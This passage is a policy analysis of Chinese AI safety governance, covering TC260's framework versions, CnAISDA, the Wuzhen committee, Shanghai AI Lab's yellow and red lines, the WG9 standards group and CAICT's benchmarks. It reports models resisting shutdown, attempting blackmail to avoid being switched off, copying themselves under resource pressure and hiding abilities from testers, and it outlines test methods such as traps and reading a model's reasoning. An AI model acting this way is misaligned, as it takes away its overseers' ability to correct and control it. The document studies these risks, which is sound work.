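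Version 1.0 sorted risks without ranking them. *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a note by the law firm DLA Piper, contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable, and sets requirements for each. TC260 did propose a graded system for the future. It also suggested registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed "a certain threshold", but it gave no number.

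Version 2.0 added the grading appendix. Sheehan and Singer list its three factors: how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. TC260 names the same three in the principles of version 3.0, where the grade is supposed to determine how strong the countermeasures are.

In this hypothetical example, a provincial power company wants an agent to balance electricity supply and demand. The factors in the table are TC260's, but the details and ratings are only illustrations.

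| Factor | The power company's agent | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Level of intelligence | Forecasts demand, makes plans and sends commands to equipment, with little supervision | High |
| Nature of the application | A serious mistake could cut power to hospitals and factories | High |
| Scale of the application | 50 million people depend on the grid | High |

This agent would rate near the top of any sensible scale. If an engineer had to approve each command, the company could argue for a lower rating on the first factor. If the company used the same model to summarise complaints in one office, the second and third ratings would fall sharply. The ratings in the appendix therefore depend as much on how AI is used as on the model itself, which makes sense for most businesses.

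This rating method suits an unreleased frontier model less well. A laboratory might have an exceptionally capable model that only 20 researchers use and that has no public application. The model would rate high on intelligence and low on scale, and its application would be hard to rate. Yet if it could deceive its testers and improve itself, it might be more dangerous than the electricity agent. A regulator would have to let intelligence outweigh scale and application.

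Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expects sector regulators to adapt it, so an energy regulator and a health regulator could give similar systems different grades. This is reasonable when the harm depends on the sector, but it leaves open who would grade a general-purpose model before anyone had chosen a use for it.

The framework's drafters have described how the checks might work afterwards. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies set out three layers of checks, in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. Tests should continue as the technology and its uses change. The company with the electricity agent would therefore retest it after an important update instead of relying on one approval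 before launch, but it would have to retest only if a regulator or a binding standard required it.

### What Chinese experts emphasised

Commentators on version 2.0 paid a lot of attention to extreme risks. Wang Yingchun, a governance researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, called the version a "major leap". According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0. Hong thought it had brought existential dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI, into policy.

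Another expert, in an interpretation published on the CAC's website, went further than the framework's own principle. The expert explained that "preventing loss of control" was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development, and mentioned a scenario of "AI breaking loose". That the CAC published the article shows that officials found this reading acceptable, but does not make it an official interpretation. Sheehan and Singer warn that such explainers are an imperfect guide to how regulators will act.

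A speaker in ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, citing version 2.0 as one sign, but that officials had not yet made up their minds about it. That seems right for version 2.0, whose drafters described AI escaping control but offered fairly general remedies.

The official presentation of version 3.0 was more practical. Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at CUPL, told state television that the main change was its attention to agents, which can cause harm outside the computer because they carry out tasks. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) printed English excerpts that don't mention self-improvement or models that deceive their testers, although TC260 had just added strong passages on both.

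Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, which helped to write the framework, also raised more immediate problems. Wang told CNR that China urgently needed regular professional tests to check for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails. If routine tests for bad data are still incomplete, reliable tests for a model that hides its abilities are probably further away.

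Xinhua's release notice similarly describes the framework's purpose and structure but omits the warning about self-improvement and the call for rules on catastrophic risk. The omissions may only reflect what editors thought would interest the public, but they suggest that the passages a foreign AI safety researcher would find most striking were not the ones the CAC most wanted to publicize.

The warnings did not mean that Beijing wanted to slow AI down. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing frontier development worldwide, with China's cooperation. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Lee reports that the foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering". TC260's principles put innovative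 development first, so officials could reject the proposal without contradicting the framework.

### Most of the text is about other risks

When version 1.0 came out, *AI Safety in China* described it as the country's first framework of this kind with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". That was fair by the standards of earlier Chinese documents, but only three of the framework's 26 risks concern cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. Four concern the collection, content, labelling and leakage of data, and others concern false information, personalised feeds that narrow what people see, and foreign interference through "cognitive warfare".

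The supply chain section shows how broadly TC260 understands *anquan*. In 2024 and again in 2026, the committee listed foreign export controls as an AI safety risk, because another country could cut off China's access to chips, software and tools. A Chinese official may see this risk as just as natural a part of AI security as a model that does not shut down when instructed. A government could therefore follow much of the framework by building its own chip industry, without making any model easier to control.

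The balance had partly shifted by version 3.0. Of the 17 risks that TC260 now attributes to the technology itself, seven concern data and one concerns unauthorised or deceptive behaviour by models. The separate sections on agents and cyberattack add much more about systems acting without permission, and the appendix on managing agents is the longest of the three appendices. The framework lists escape from human control in the fuller sense among the derivative risks, which the official English text covers in about three pages.

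Concern about content also influences the technical passages. When TC260 explains how an attacker might slip malicious instructions into a model's input, the harm it mentions is that the model could produce illegal information. The same technique could make an agent send money or delete files. TC260 knows this, since it discusses hijacked agents elsewhere, but it began from illegal content, the problem Chinese regulators have worked on longest.

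Counting risks doesn't show how important each one is, because one catastrophe could matter more than 20 smaller harms. The framework's greater weakness is that TC260 does not say which risks should come first. Sheehan and Singer also question which of the nearly 30 risks in version 2.0 take priority, and they expect political content to stay at the centre of binding regulation. A company with a limited safety budget could spend all of it on content and data and still claim to follow large parts of the framework.

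No version contains binding duties or penalties. Version 1.0 proposed that future rules require registration and life-cycle safety protection for systems above a certain threshold, but it did not specify the threshold. TC260 also sets no capability thresholds, such as a level of hacking skill at which a developer must stop training or keep a model private, whereas Shanghai AI Lab's frontier risk framework has "yellow lines" and "red lines". If a developer found that its model could disable a shutdown script, TC260's framework would explain why that is a concern and offer some advice, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

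Officials could still use the text against a company. Wen calls it a yardstick that regulators can apply when they supervise AI businesses, even though it isn't mandatory, and thinks following it would also help companies win users' trust. The CAC has wide discretion when it reviews filings, so developers have some reason to follow it. But Lee argues that they usually have stronger reasons to attend to political content, where a mistake can endanger their business now, than to dangerous abilities their models may develop later.

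## The China AI Safety and Development Association and other expert groups

While TC260 was writing about extreme risks, a small group of Chinese scientists and former officials was building organisations to discuss them with foreign governments. The best known is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Like the expert committee, city institutes and industry alliance that work on the same problems, it has no power over companies, so the influence of these groups depends largely on who belongs to them.

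### A counterpart to the foreign safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities such as helping a beginner launch a cyberattack, at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. A foreign institute that wanted to work with China had no obvious partner. In October 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommended five: CAICT for testing, Shanghai AI Lab for technical research, TC260 for standards, and both the Beijing Academy of AI and Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua University for international cooperation.

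*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of what happened next, drawing on dozens of interviews. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute. The following month, the Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some experts took as a sign that the leadership cared about frontier risks. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing for the role, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng Yi showed a United Nations audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name.

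Singer and colleagues give most of the credit to a few well-connected advisers:

- *Andrew Yao*, the Turing Award winner, had received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. Yao told the World AI Conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".
- *Xue Lan* advises the State Council from outside government. Xue chaired the science ministry's expert body that in 2021 called for AI to remain under human control.
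- *Fu Ying*, the former vice foreign minister, became the association's main public advocate, although its website does not mention her.
- *Zeng Yi* had announced a separate "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and had already warned the UN Security Council about extinction.

They launched CnAISDA in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, which Xue's institute hosted with Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Concordia AI lists eight founding members. Three are universities or academies (Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation), three are state-backed laboratories (the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Qi Zhi Institute), and two are think tanks under the industry ministry (CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development). If Xue's institute counts as part of Tsinghua, all of the five bodies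 recommended in October 2024 joined except TC260.

The Center for Information Industry Development was a surprising choice because it had done little on AI safety. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest it might provide administrative support, or represent development interests among members mostly concerned with safety.

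### A network without staff or powers

As of June 2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own. Its telephone number and address were Tsinghua's, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 staff. CnAISDA does not test models, although CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of AI do so separately.

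Canada, France and India had also divided the work among existing institutions. The arrangement spared Beijing from choosing a winner among the rival groups. CnAISDA included catastrophic risks in its launch document, whereas France and India did not discuss the possible loss of control over advanced AI when they announced their institutes.

That document, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in both languages, makes six proposals. Governments would negotiate mainly through the UN, while safety institutes would discuss common risks and share good practice. Countries should know about the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. It also proposes that rich AI powers help developing countries build their own capacity for safety work.

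The two versions differ on early warning, one of the most important points. In English, the association wants scientists and governments to agree on red lines and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that could bring catastrophe or threaten human existence. In Chinese, it asks for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. A threshold would require someone to decide in advance which test results are alarming, so the Chinese version is easier to satisfy. The association's name also differs, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this may be a deliberate adjustment to each audience.

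### The 2025 plenary

Singer and colleagues proposed treating the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of the association's influence in China. They would look at how seriously the country's leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed.

CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary there on development and safety. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the plenary was the conference's first main session to deal explicitly with safety, and the association's first major public activity since Paris. Yao, Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton took part. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

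Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, told the plenary that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before. Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the commission might be backing the association. Huo's appearance makes that more likely, though other parts of the government could also have been involved.

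The test had mixed results. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and said that humans should always control AI, but the official summary of his speech added little to the previous year's. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at the conference, up from 15 in 2024. The plenary did produce a new version of the Chinese AI industry's safety commitments, with more signatories but no clear limits on dangerous models.

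### A committee inside the CAC's conference

Zeng also helps to run a second group, which is more directly connected to the CAC, China's main AI regulator. The CAC organises the World Internet Conference, held every year in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. In 2024 the conference set up a permanent committee on AI with programmes on standards, industry, and safety and governance. China Daily (2025) names Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, as the committee's chief chair. Zeng leads the safety programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the two presented its first big report at Wuzhen on 8 November 2025 (China Daily, 2025).

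The contributors came from universities, international bodies and companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax. They also included the legal scholar Zhang Linghan and staff from CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, the resulting text by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, warns that AI could threaten strategic security, international peace "and even human survival". It describes how failures might spread across borders through energy, transport and finance, and how autonomous weapons might escalate a war if they get out of control.

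For these risks, Zeng and colleagues propose four international mechanisms, each with a precedent from another field.

| Mechanism | What countries would do | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus on AI escaping human control | Set requirements for AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work, and trace its final uses | Biological and chemical weapons conventions |
| Monitoring of frontier models | Test models jointly, share risk indicators and report dangers | International nuclear inspections and accident warnings |
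| Governance of critical resources | Agree on rules for computing power, data, algorithms and chips | World Trade Organization, and aviation and shipping standards |
| Emergency response | Suspend dangerous research, freeze funds or halt a model's deployment | The World Health Organization's emergency committee |

The fourth is the most ambitious, since a power to suspend research would go beyond the CAC's generative AI rules. But in the passage on emergencies, Zeng and colleagues do not say who would order the suspension or what evidence would justify it. Elsewhere, they suggest a UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, whose members could gradually accept binding duties through treaties. That would probably take many years, and they complain that international negotiations move far more slowly than AI does.

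Some of the precedents are also weaker than they look in the table. The Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding way to verify compliance, as Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, argues in an essay that Concordia AI summarised. The proposal on resources would serve Chinese interests as well as safety. Zeng and colleagues want fairer access to chips and computing power, and criticise export controls as a zero-sum approach that makes cooperation harder.

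Their section on major risks takes up fewer than three of the 39 pages, and much of the rest concerns inequality between countries and the role of the UN. Still, Concordia AI found far more emphasis on frontier safety than in earlier publications from the conference, and thought the text could shape the CAC's views. The CAC may also have influenced the committee, which wants to guard against risks to "human survival and development". An expert had earlier used much the same phrase on the CAC's website to explain version 2.0 of TC260's framework.

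Political leaders showed less interest. The official summaries of the 2025 opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, and Concordia AI concluded that experts, more than senior officials, were driving the discussion of frontier risk.

### The 2026 study of frontier AI

The committee's next project dealt with frontier AI from the start. On 20 March 2026, more than 50 experts met in Beijing and online to discuss a draft outline. Xue Lan gave one of the opening talks, and staff from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax joined the discussion. According to the World Internet Conference, Zeng said the study would compare where countries agree and disagree about the risks and examine whether existing governance could keep up. The organisers planned to make it the first of an annual series and release the findings at Wuzhen that November.

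Of the outcomes at Wuzhen, an initiative on "open" AI with 18 proposals received the most attention. Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) highlights the initiative and does not mention the frontier study. The short news item may have omitted the study for brevity, but the choice fits the previous year's priorities.

Zeng argued at the summit that governments should provide safety as a public service. In an interview with Guangming Online, *乌镇声音｜曾毅* (2026), he proposed that officials warn companies about hidden dangers and help fix them, and that countries notify one another of serious incidents. Otherwise, he said, each country would have to "reinvent the wheel" to build its own protections. Zeng also said research had shown that models could become highly safe without any real loss of problem-solving ability. If that holds for the strongest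 models, developers have one less major reason to resist safety work, but the interview gives no figures to support the claim.

### The Beijing and Shanghai institutes

Zeng also leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works somewhat like a safety institute for the city. Singer and colleagues report that it appears to test the safety of Chinese models. The institute helped to organise the March 2026 meeting on the frontier study. Because Zeng also co-leads the committee's programme and helped to build CnAISDA, similar warnings from the three bodies are weaker evidence of a broad consensus than they might seem.

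Several institutions in Shanghai work on AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab's centre for safe and trustworthy AI develops tests and training methods. A smaller group with a page on Fudan University's website has turned to more distant risks. It released a study of ethical responses to artificial superintelligence at the 2026 World AI Conference, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026). A philosophy researcher at Fudan led the writing.

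### What companies promised

The AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT manages, obtained safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies on 24 December 2024. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI. The companies agreed to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their hardware and software, be more open with outsiders, and support research on frontier safety. Concordia AI called the commitments the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had taken.

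The alliance's commitments require a company to test its models, but not to say which result would delay a launch. They leave out an important part of the international pledge made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, in which developers promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to act when a model reached them. Only three Chinese companies have joined the Seoul pledge: Zhipu AI, and later 01.AI and MiniMax.

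CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as references. By July, a public website listed 43 practices, but Concordia AI found the descriptions too general to show what any one company was doing.

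The version released at CnAISDA's plenary that month had 22 signatories. The five newcomers were Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, which mostly make phones, network equipment or security products and do not develop frontier models. The sixth commitment now covers preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, but it no longer mentions agents or robots and does not define a frontier risk. In a seventh commitment, signatories promise to take part in international dialogue. No version includes penalties, so a signatory that ignored the commitments would risk mainly its reputation and its relationship with CAICT.

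### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI tried to supply the missing thresholds in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025. Concordia AI is also the main English-language source on the framework, and when it calls the framework China's first comprehensive one for severe AI risks, it is partly judging its own work.

The framework grew out of an idea that Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, calls the "45-degree law". On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, a line at 45 degrees would mean that both improve at the same rate. Zhou proposed yellow lines to give early warning and red lines to mark the limits that a model should not cross. The framework sets such lines in seven areas:

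- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical threats
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that systems carry out autonomously and without control
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion

A developer identifies the risks, sets a yellow line and a red line for each, then tests the model against them. A model that passes the yellow line in one area may stay well below it in another. Suppose the yellow line for cyberattacks is the ability to exploit a known weakness on a practice machine, and the red line is the ability to break into a defended company network without help. A model that could do only the first would be between the lines. Its developer would have to consider stronger protections, such as restricting access to the model, and test it again as it improved.

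Alongside the framework, the laboratory published a long technical report on tests of 18 leading models for signs of crossing either line. Other researchers can dispute these tests, which makes the framework easier to examine than the alliance's list of practices. The hardest problem is a model that hides its abilities from testers. Such a model could seem to be below the yellow line for cyberattacks or biological threats, so a reassuring score in those areas is only as reliable as the test for deception.

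The framework is a guideline that no regulator requires developers to adopt. But officials know about the thinking behind it, since Huo praised the 45-degree law at the CnAISDA plenary as a leading domestic example of frontier safety work.

### Facing abroad, with some effect at home

Singer and colleagues argue that CnAISDA's main purpose is to represent China in international discussions, and that the government probably supports it mostly to secure a place in them. The association's English website, its launch in Paris and its lack of a testing programme all support this view. Much of the World Internet Conference committee's work is also aimed at an international audience, since it addresses its proposals mainly to the UN and other governments.

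Foreign cooperation has been hard to arrange. The United States had put the Beijing Academy of AI, one of CnAISDA's founders, on a trade blacklist, which complicates contact with it. In June 2025 the United States also renamed its own safety institute as the new administration put more emphasis on opportunity. Singapore has worked with the academy on testing, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations. If such partnerships stay rare, CnAISDA will struggle to do even the job it seems designed for.

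Singer and colleagues take the Politburo's April 2025 study session as a sign that the CnAISDA group may be influencing China's leadership, though the session's proposals could also have come from older cybersecurity rules. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who had not been a public voice on frontier safety, briefed the Politburo at the session. In July, he warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human prediction and control. Concern about frontier risks had therefore reached at least one adviser outside the group that founded the association.

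CAICT, a think tank and CnAISDA member, provides evidence to the contrary. Four months after Yu warned the plenary about weapons of mass destruction, CAICT published a 58-page study of AI safety that did not discuss them, which surprised Concordia AI. The study also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. Yu's strong speech to an international audience had not yet changed the priorities that CAICT set out at home.

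Singer and colleagues expected the association to matter mainly by raising its members' standing, and later appointments fit that prediction. Zhou Bowen and officials from CAICT now help lead TC260's working group on AI safety, where they can put tests and thresholds into national standards, which CnAISDA cannot do. Zhou and CAICT were influential before CnAISDA existed, so they might have gained these positions without it.

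## The standards working group and the state-backed safety tests

TC260 published its first plan for AI safety standards in January 2025 to put its Safety Governance Framework into practice. A standard can go further than the framework by specifying which test a developer should run and which result counts as a failure. TC260 has since set up a working group to write such standards, and CAICT has widened its own tests. But the published results on deception and loss of control still come mainly from research laboratories and Concordia AI.

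### The 2025 plan and the emergency guide

TC260's plan, the AI Safety Standards System 1.0, was a draft for public comment that listed 24 standards. Some already existed or were in progress, including standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. Standards on loss of control, agents, risk assessment and alignment were only planned.

The most specific proposal on loss of control was a guide to building guardrails, the filters and limits that developers put around a model. Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing the guide. Guardrails can block a command only if the developer has thought to forbid it, and they offer less protection against a model that looks for ways around its restrictions.

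The industry ministry was working on a parallel plan. Its AI standards committee, founded in December 2024, released a draft in March 2025 that included standards on agents, risk classification and ways of explaining how models reach their results. The committee expected to finish the standards in two to three years. It issued the final plan in July 2025, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). These are industry standards, which rank below the national standards that TC260 drafts.

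TC260 moved faster on emergencies, publishing a practice guide for AI service providers on 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 of the framework. The guide covers incidents involving harmful or illegal content, data leaks and tampering, and cyberattacks on AI systems. A company grades each incident by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. False information on a scale that threatened national security would be level 1, the most serious, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be level 2, or "major". The company then limits the damage, for example by suspending the service or retraining the model, and reports significant incidents to regulators.

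The guide barely covers frontier risk. Its examples of harmful content include an AI system sharing hacking techniques, but Concordia AI found no reference to loss of control or to other kinds of dangerous misuse.

The grading system would also give too low a grade to an early sign of lost control. For example, a developer might discover in an internal test that its model has disabled a shutdown script. With no lost service, leaked data or public attention, the incident would score very low on all three measures, and the developer could reasonably decide that it had nothing to report. The response teams, drills and reporting channels would still be useful in a worse emergency if someone recognised the emergency.

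### Who runs WG9

Until 2026, TC260 handled AI safety mainly through a special group for emerging technologies, which also covered quantum computing. On 20 March it announced WG9, a working group for AI safety alone. The chair is Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. Concordia AI lists four vice-chairs:

- Zhang Zhen, from CNCERT, the emergency response centre for cyber incidents
- Wei Kai, from CAICT
- Sheng Xiaobao, from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security
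- Hou Yuanwei, from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a government cybersecurity body

Three of the four vice-chairs therefore come from cybersecurity or the police. Their background makes WG9 likely to start from the methods of cybersecurity, as the drafters of the emergency guide did. They may still pay attention to frontier risk. After the first version of TC260's framework came out, a researcher at Hou's centre drew attention to its provisions on human control and value alignment in a journal that the centre oversees.

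Zhou's laboratory has more experience of testing for unusual risks. In a 2025 study, its researchers looked for self-replication in 21 language models acting as agents. They used two situations in which an agent might copy itself without an instruction to do so. In one, the system came under a sudden heavy load. In the other, the agent faced a cut in the resources it needed to operate. The researchers then checked four stages:

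1. Does the model recognise that its situation calls for action?
2. Does it form an intention to replicate?
3. Does it succeed in making a copy?
4. Does it check that the copy has achieved its purpose?

More than half of the models tended towards "uncontrolled self-replication", according to Concordia AI. The laboratory tested for self-replication again in February 2026, along with deception and uncontrolled AI research, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026).

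A standard could use the four stages almost as they are, because an assessor can observe something at each one. WG9 would still have to decide how many copies in how many trials should count as a failure. It would also need to decide how much a staged scenario reveals, since a model that copies itself inside a researcher's test environment may be unable to keep a copy running anywhere else.

### What WG9 plans to write

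WG9's mandate includes "proposing a structured AI safety standards system", which Concordia AI takes as a reference to the January 2025 plan. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. The priorities TC260 published on 4 April were less ambitious. They are only subject headings, so the second column of this table is inferred from them and the earlier plan.

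| Priority for 2026 | Possible connection with frontier risk |
|---|---|
| Grading the security of AI applications | Could lead to stricter duties for the most dangerous uses |
| Assessing the maturity of security capabilities | Could improve safety practice in general |
| Humanlike companion services | None apparent |
| Agent safety | Could cover systems that act without permission |
| Safety guardrails | TC260's 2025 plan linked guardrails to loss of control |
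| Data security and personal information | None apparent |

None of the headings mentions deception, self-replication or weapons. The entry on companions shows how closely TC260 follows the CAC's timetable, since the CAC issued its rules on companion services the same month.

WG9 held its second plenary of the year in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). There seems to be no public list of the 16, so outsiders can't tell how many concern frontier risk. If the proposals follow the April priorities, those on agents and guardrails are the most likely to address it.

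As of spring 2026, TC260 had not revised its 2025 plan to match version 2.0 of the framework. Concordia AI thought a revision might be among WG9's first tasks, and considered it an important sign of how seriously the group would take the work. No revision seems to have appeared since, although TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework in September. If none has, the committee's only public list of planned standards was written when the framework had only one sentence on AI escaping human control.

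Writing the standards will also take time. TC260 released its testing document for generative AI in February 2024, and the national standard that replaced it took effect 21 months later, although much of the text already existed. At the same pace, a standard proposed at the May plenary would take effect in early 2028.

### How CAICT tests models

CAICT has been testing models while the standards are in preparation. In April 2024, it worked with more than 30 other organisations through the AI Industry Alliance to launch its AI Safety Benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. CAICT says the benchmark has more than a million test items and uses over 20 attack methods to test models on prohibited content, data security and social ethics.

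Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them, issues certificates and publishes the results, mostly without naming the models. A company with a weak product therefore risks little by taking part, but customers can't use the results to avoid that product.

The first version of the tests included some questions about AI turning against people, under topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* noted that later updates were much narrower. ChinAI is a newsletter by Jeffrey Ding, a George Washington University political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI. Ding at first thought the updated tests covered little more than hallucinations, but corrected this after finding detailed tests of coding models.

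| Period | What CAICT tested | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Hallucinations in 15 models | Every model had a hallucination rate above 10% |
| July 2025 | Safety of 15 open-source coding models | Nine at medium risk and two at high risk |
| Early 2026 | Agents that run on users' devices | Little harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks |
| By spring 2026 | Self-awareness, deception and loss of control | None |

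CAICT's coding test shows most clearly how it scores a model. Its staff turned pieces of real open-source code into risky requests and added 13 methods of attack, which produced more than 15,000 test items in nine programming languages. They tested nine models from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek.

People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, according to Concordia AI, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced techniques to get past their safeguards. They resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes. CAICT then rated the risk of one model as "controllable," three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

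These measurements are useful for judging how much a model could help an inexperienced hacker, which is a frontier risk, but less useful for deciding whether the model should go on sale, because a "high" grade has no automatic consequence.

Other tests are closer to the content regulators' concerns. CAICT and the technology company Ant Group examined the written reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model produces before it answers. They found sensitive categories of content in 6 percent of cases and called this a "new type of content security risk". Foreign laboratories read the same kind of reasoning for signs that a model is planning to deceive them. CAICT recommends this use in its January 2026 report, but its published result concerned forbidden content.

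### Why CAICT ranked loss of control medium to low

CAICT published two reports with very similar titles within about two months. The ranking of loss of control appears in the first, a study of 24 November 2025 that ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) calls the "AI Safety/Security Research Report", and not in the second, the governance report of January 2026. Concordia AI says the November study has 58 pages and ChinAI says it has 40, but both describe the same coding tests with the same grades, so they almost certainly mean the same report.

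The November study proposes ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Concordia AI summarises the result as follows.

| Priority | CAICT's reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious harm, very likely, already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Fairly low severity, but very likely, with mature technology | Chatbots in certain industries leak data |
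| Medium to low | Very severe, but unlikely in the near term, with immature technology | AGI becomes self-aware or escapes control |
| Low | Early experiments, or harm of limited scope | Uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage |

CAICT added that loss of control deserved long-term monitoring and technical preparation as AI improved. It was ranking governance measures by urgency. A regulator can act immediately on chatbots that leak information, but it can't easily write a good test for a system that nobody has built.

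But the ranking gives too little weight to severity. Suppose, for illustration, that a data leak is almost certain in a given year and does one unit of harm, while a loss of control has a one in 1,000 chance and would do 10,000 units. The expected harm is about one unit from the leak and ten from the loss of control, so low likelihood alone can't justify ranking a catastrophe below a data leak. CAICT's third factor makes the problem worse, because immature technology is probably the main reason for the low likelihood and so lowers the risk's ranking twice.

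The study also tied loss of control closely to self-awareness, as the first version of TC260's framework had. It cited a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language. This is weak evidence, since two programs can exchange data in a machine format without being aware of anything.

CAICT gave better evidence two months later. Its January report described an experiment by Palisade Research, an American non-profit, in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in seven of 100 tests, and another test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the people about to switch it off. CAICT listed these results among the current difficulties of controlling AI. In the same paragraph, it wrote that research on superintelligence was moving from theory into early practice. It discussed the possibility of self-aware AI only in a closing passage on the distant future. The report did not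 revise the November ranking, but its examples make it harder to maintain the distinction between current models and future AGI.

CAICT also observed in November that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods for different purposes. Foreign testers concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers mostly check whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

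### Benchmark 2.0

CAICT released version 2.0 of its benchmark on 10 February 2026. The largest change is a new frontier safety dimension, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI, which called the update CAICT's most comprehensive so far, also lists new tests for agents and for industries such as energy, finance and transport. The new dimension is compatible with the November ranking, because testing for a risk is one way to monitor it.

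In its January account of version 2.0, CAICT named the frontier dimension but gave no sample questions, scoring rule or pass mark for it. These would be hard to write. Testers can find hallucinations by comparing a model's answers with a reliable source, but to find deception they need some evidence of what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test.

CAICT's January report does describe three ways of getting such evidence:

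- *Confusing the model about its situation.* Testers make it hard for the model to tell whether it is in training, in a test or in use, so that it can't save its good behaviour for the test.
- *Setting traps.* They disguise a test as a routine task and see whether the model reveals abilities it had concealed, especially in chemistry and biology.
- *Reading its reasoning.* They monitor the model's written reasoning as well as its answers, and look for differences between the two.

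The report credits all three to foreign groups, including Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI. It also admits that methods for identifying and testing AI risks are seriously inadequate (严重不足) and that testers struggle to measure even hallucination and bias in a standard way. Results are hard to compare because institutions do not agree on test data or measures.

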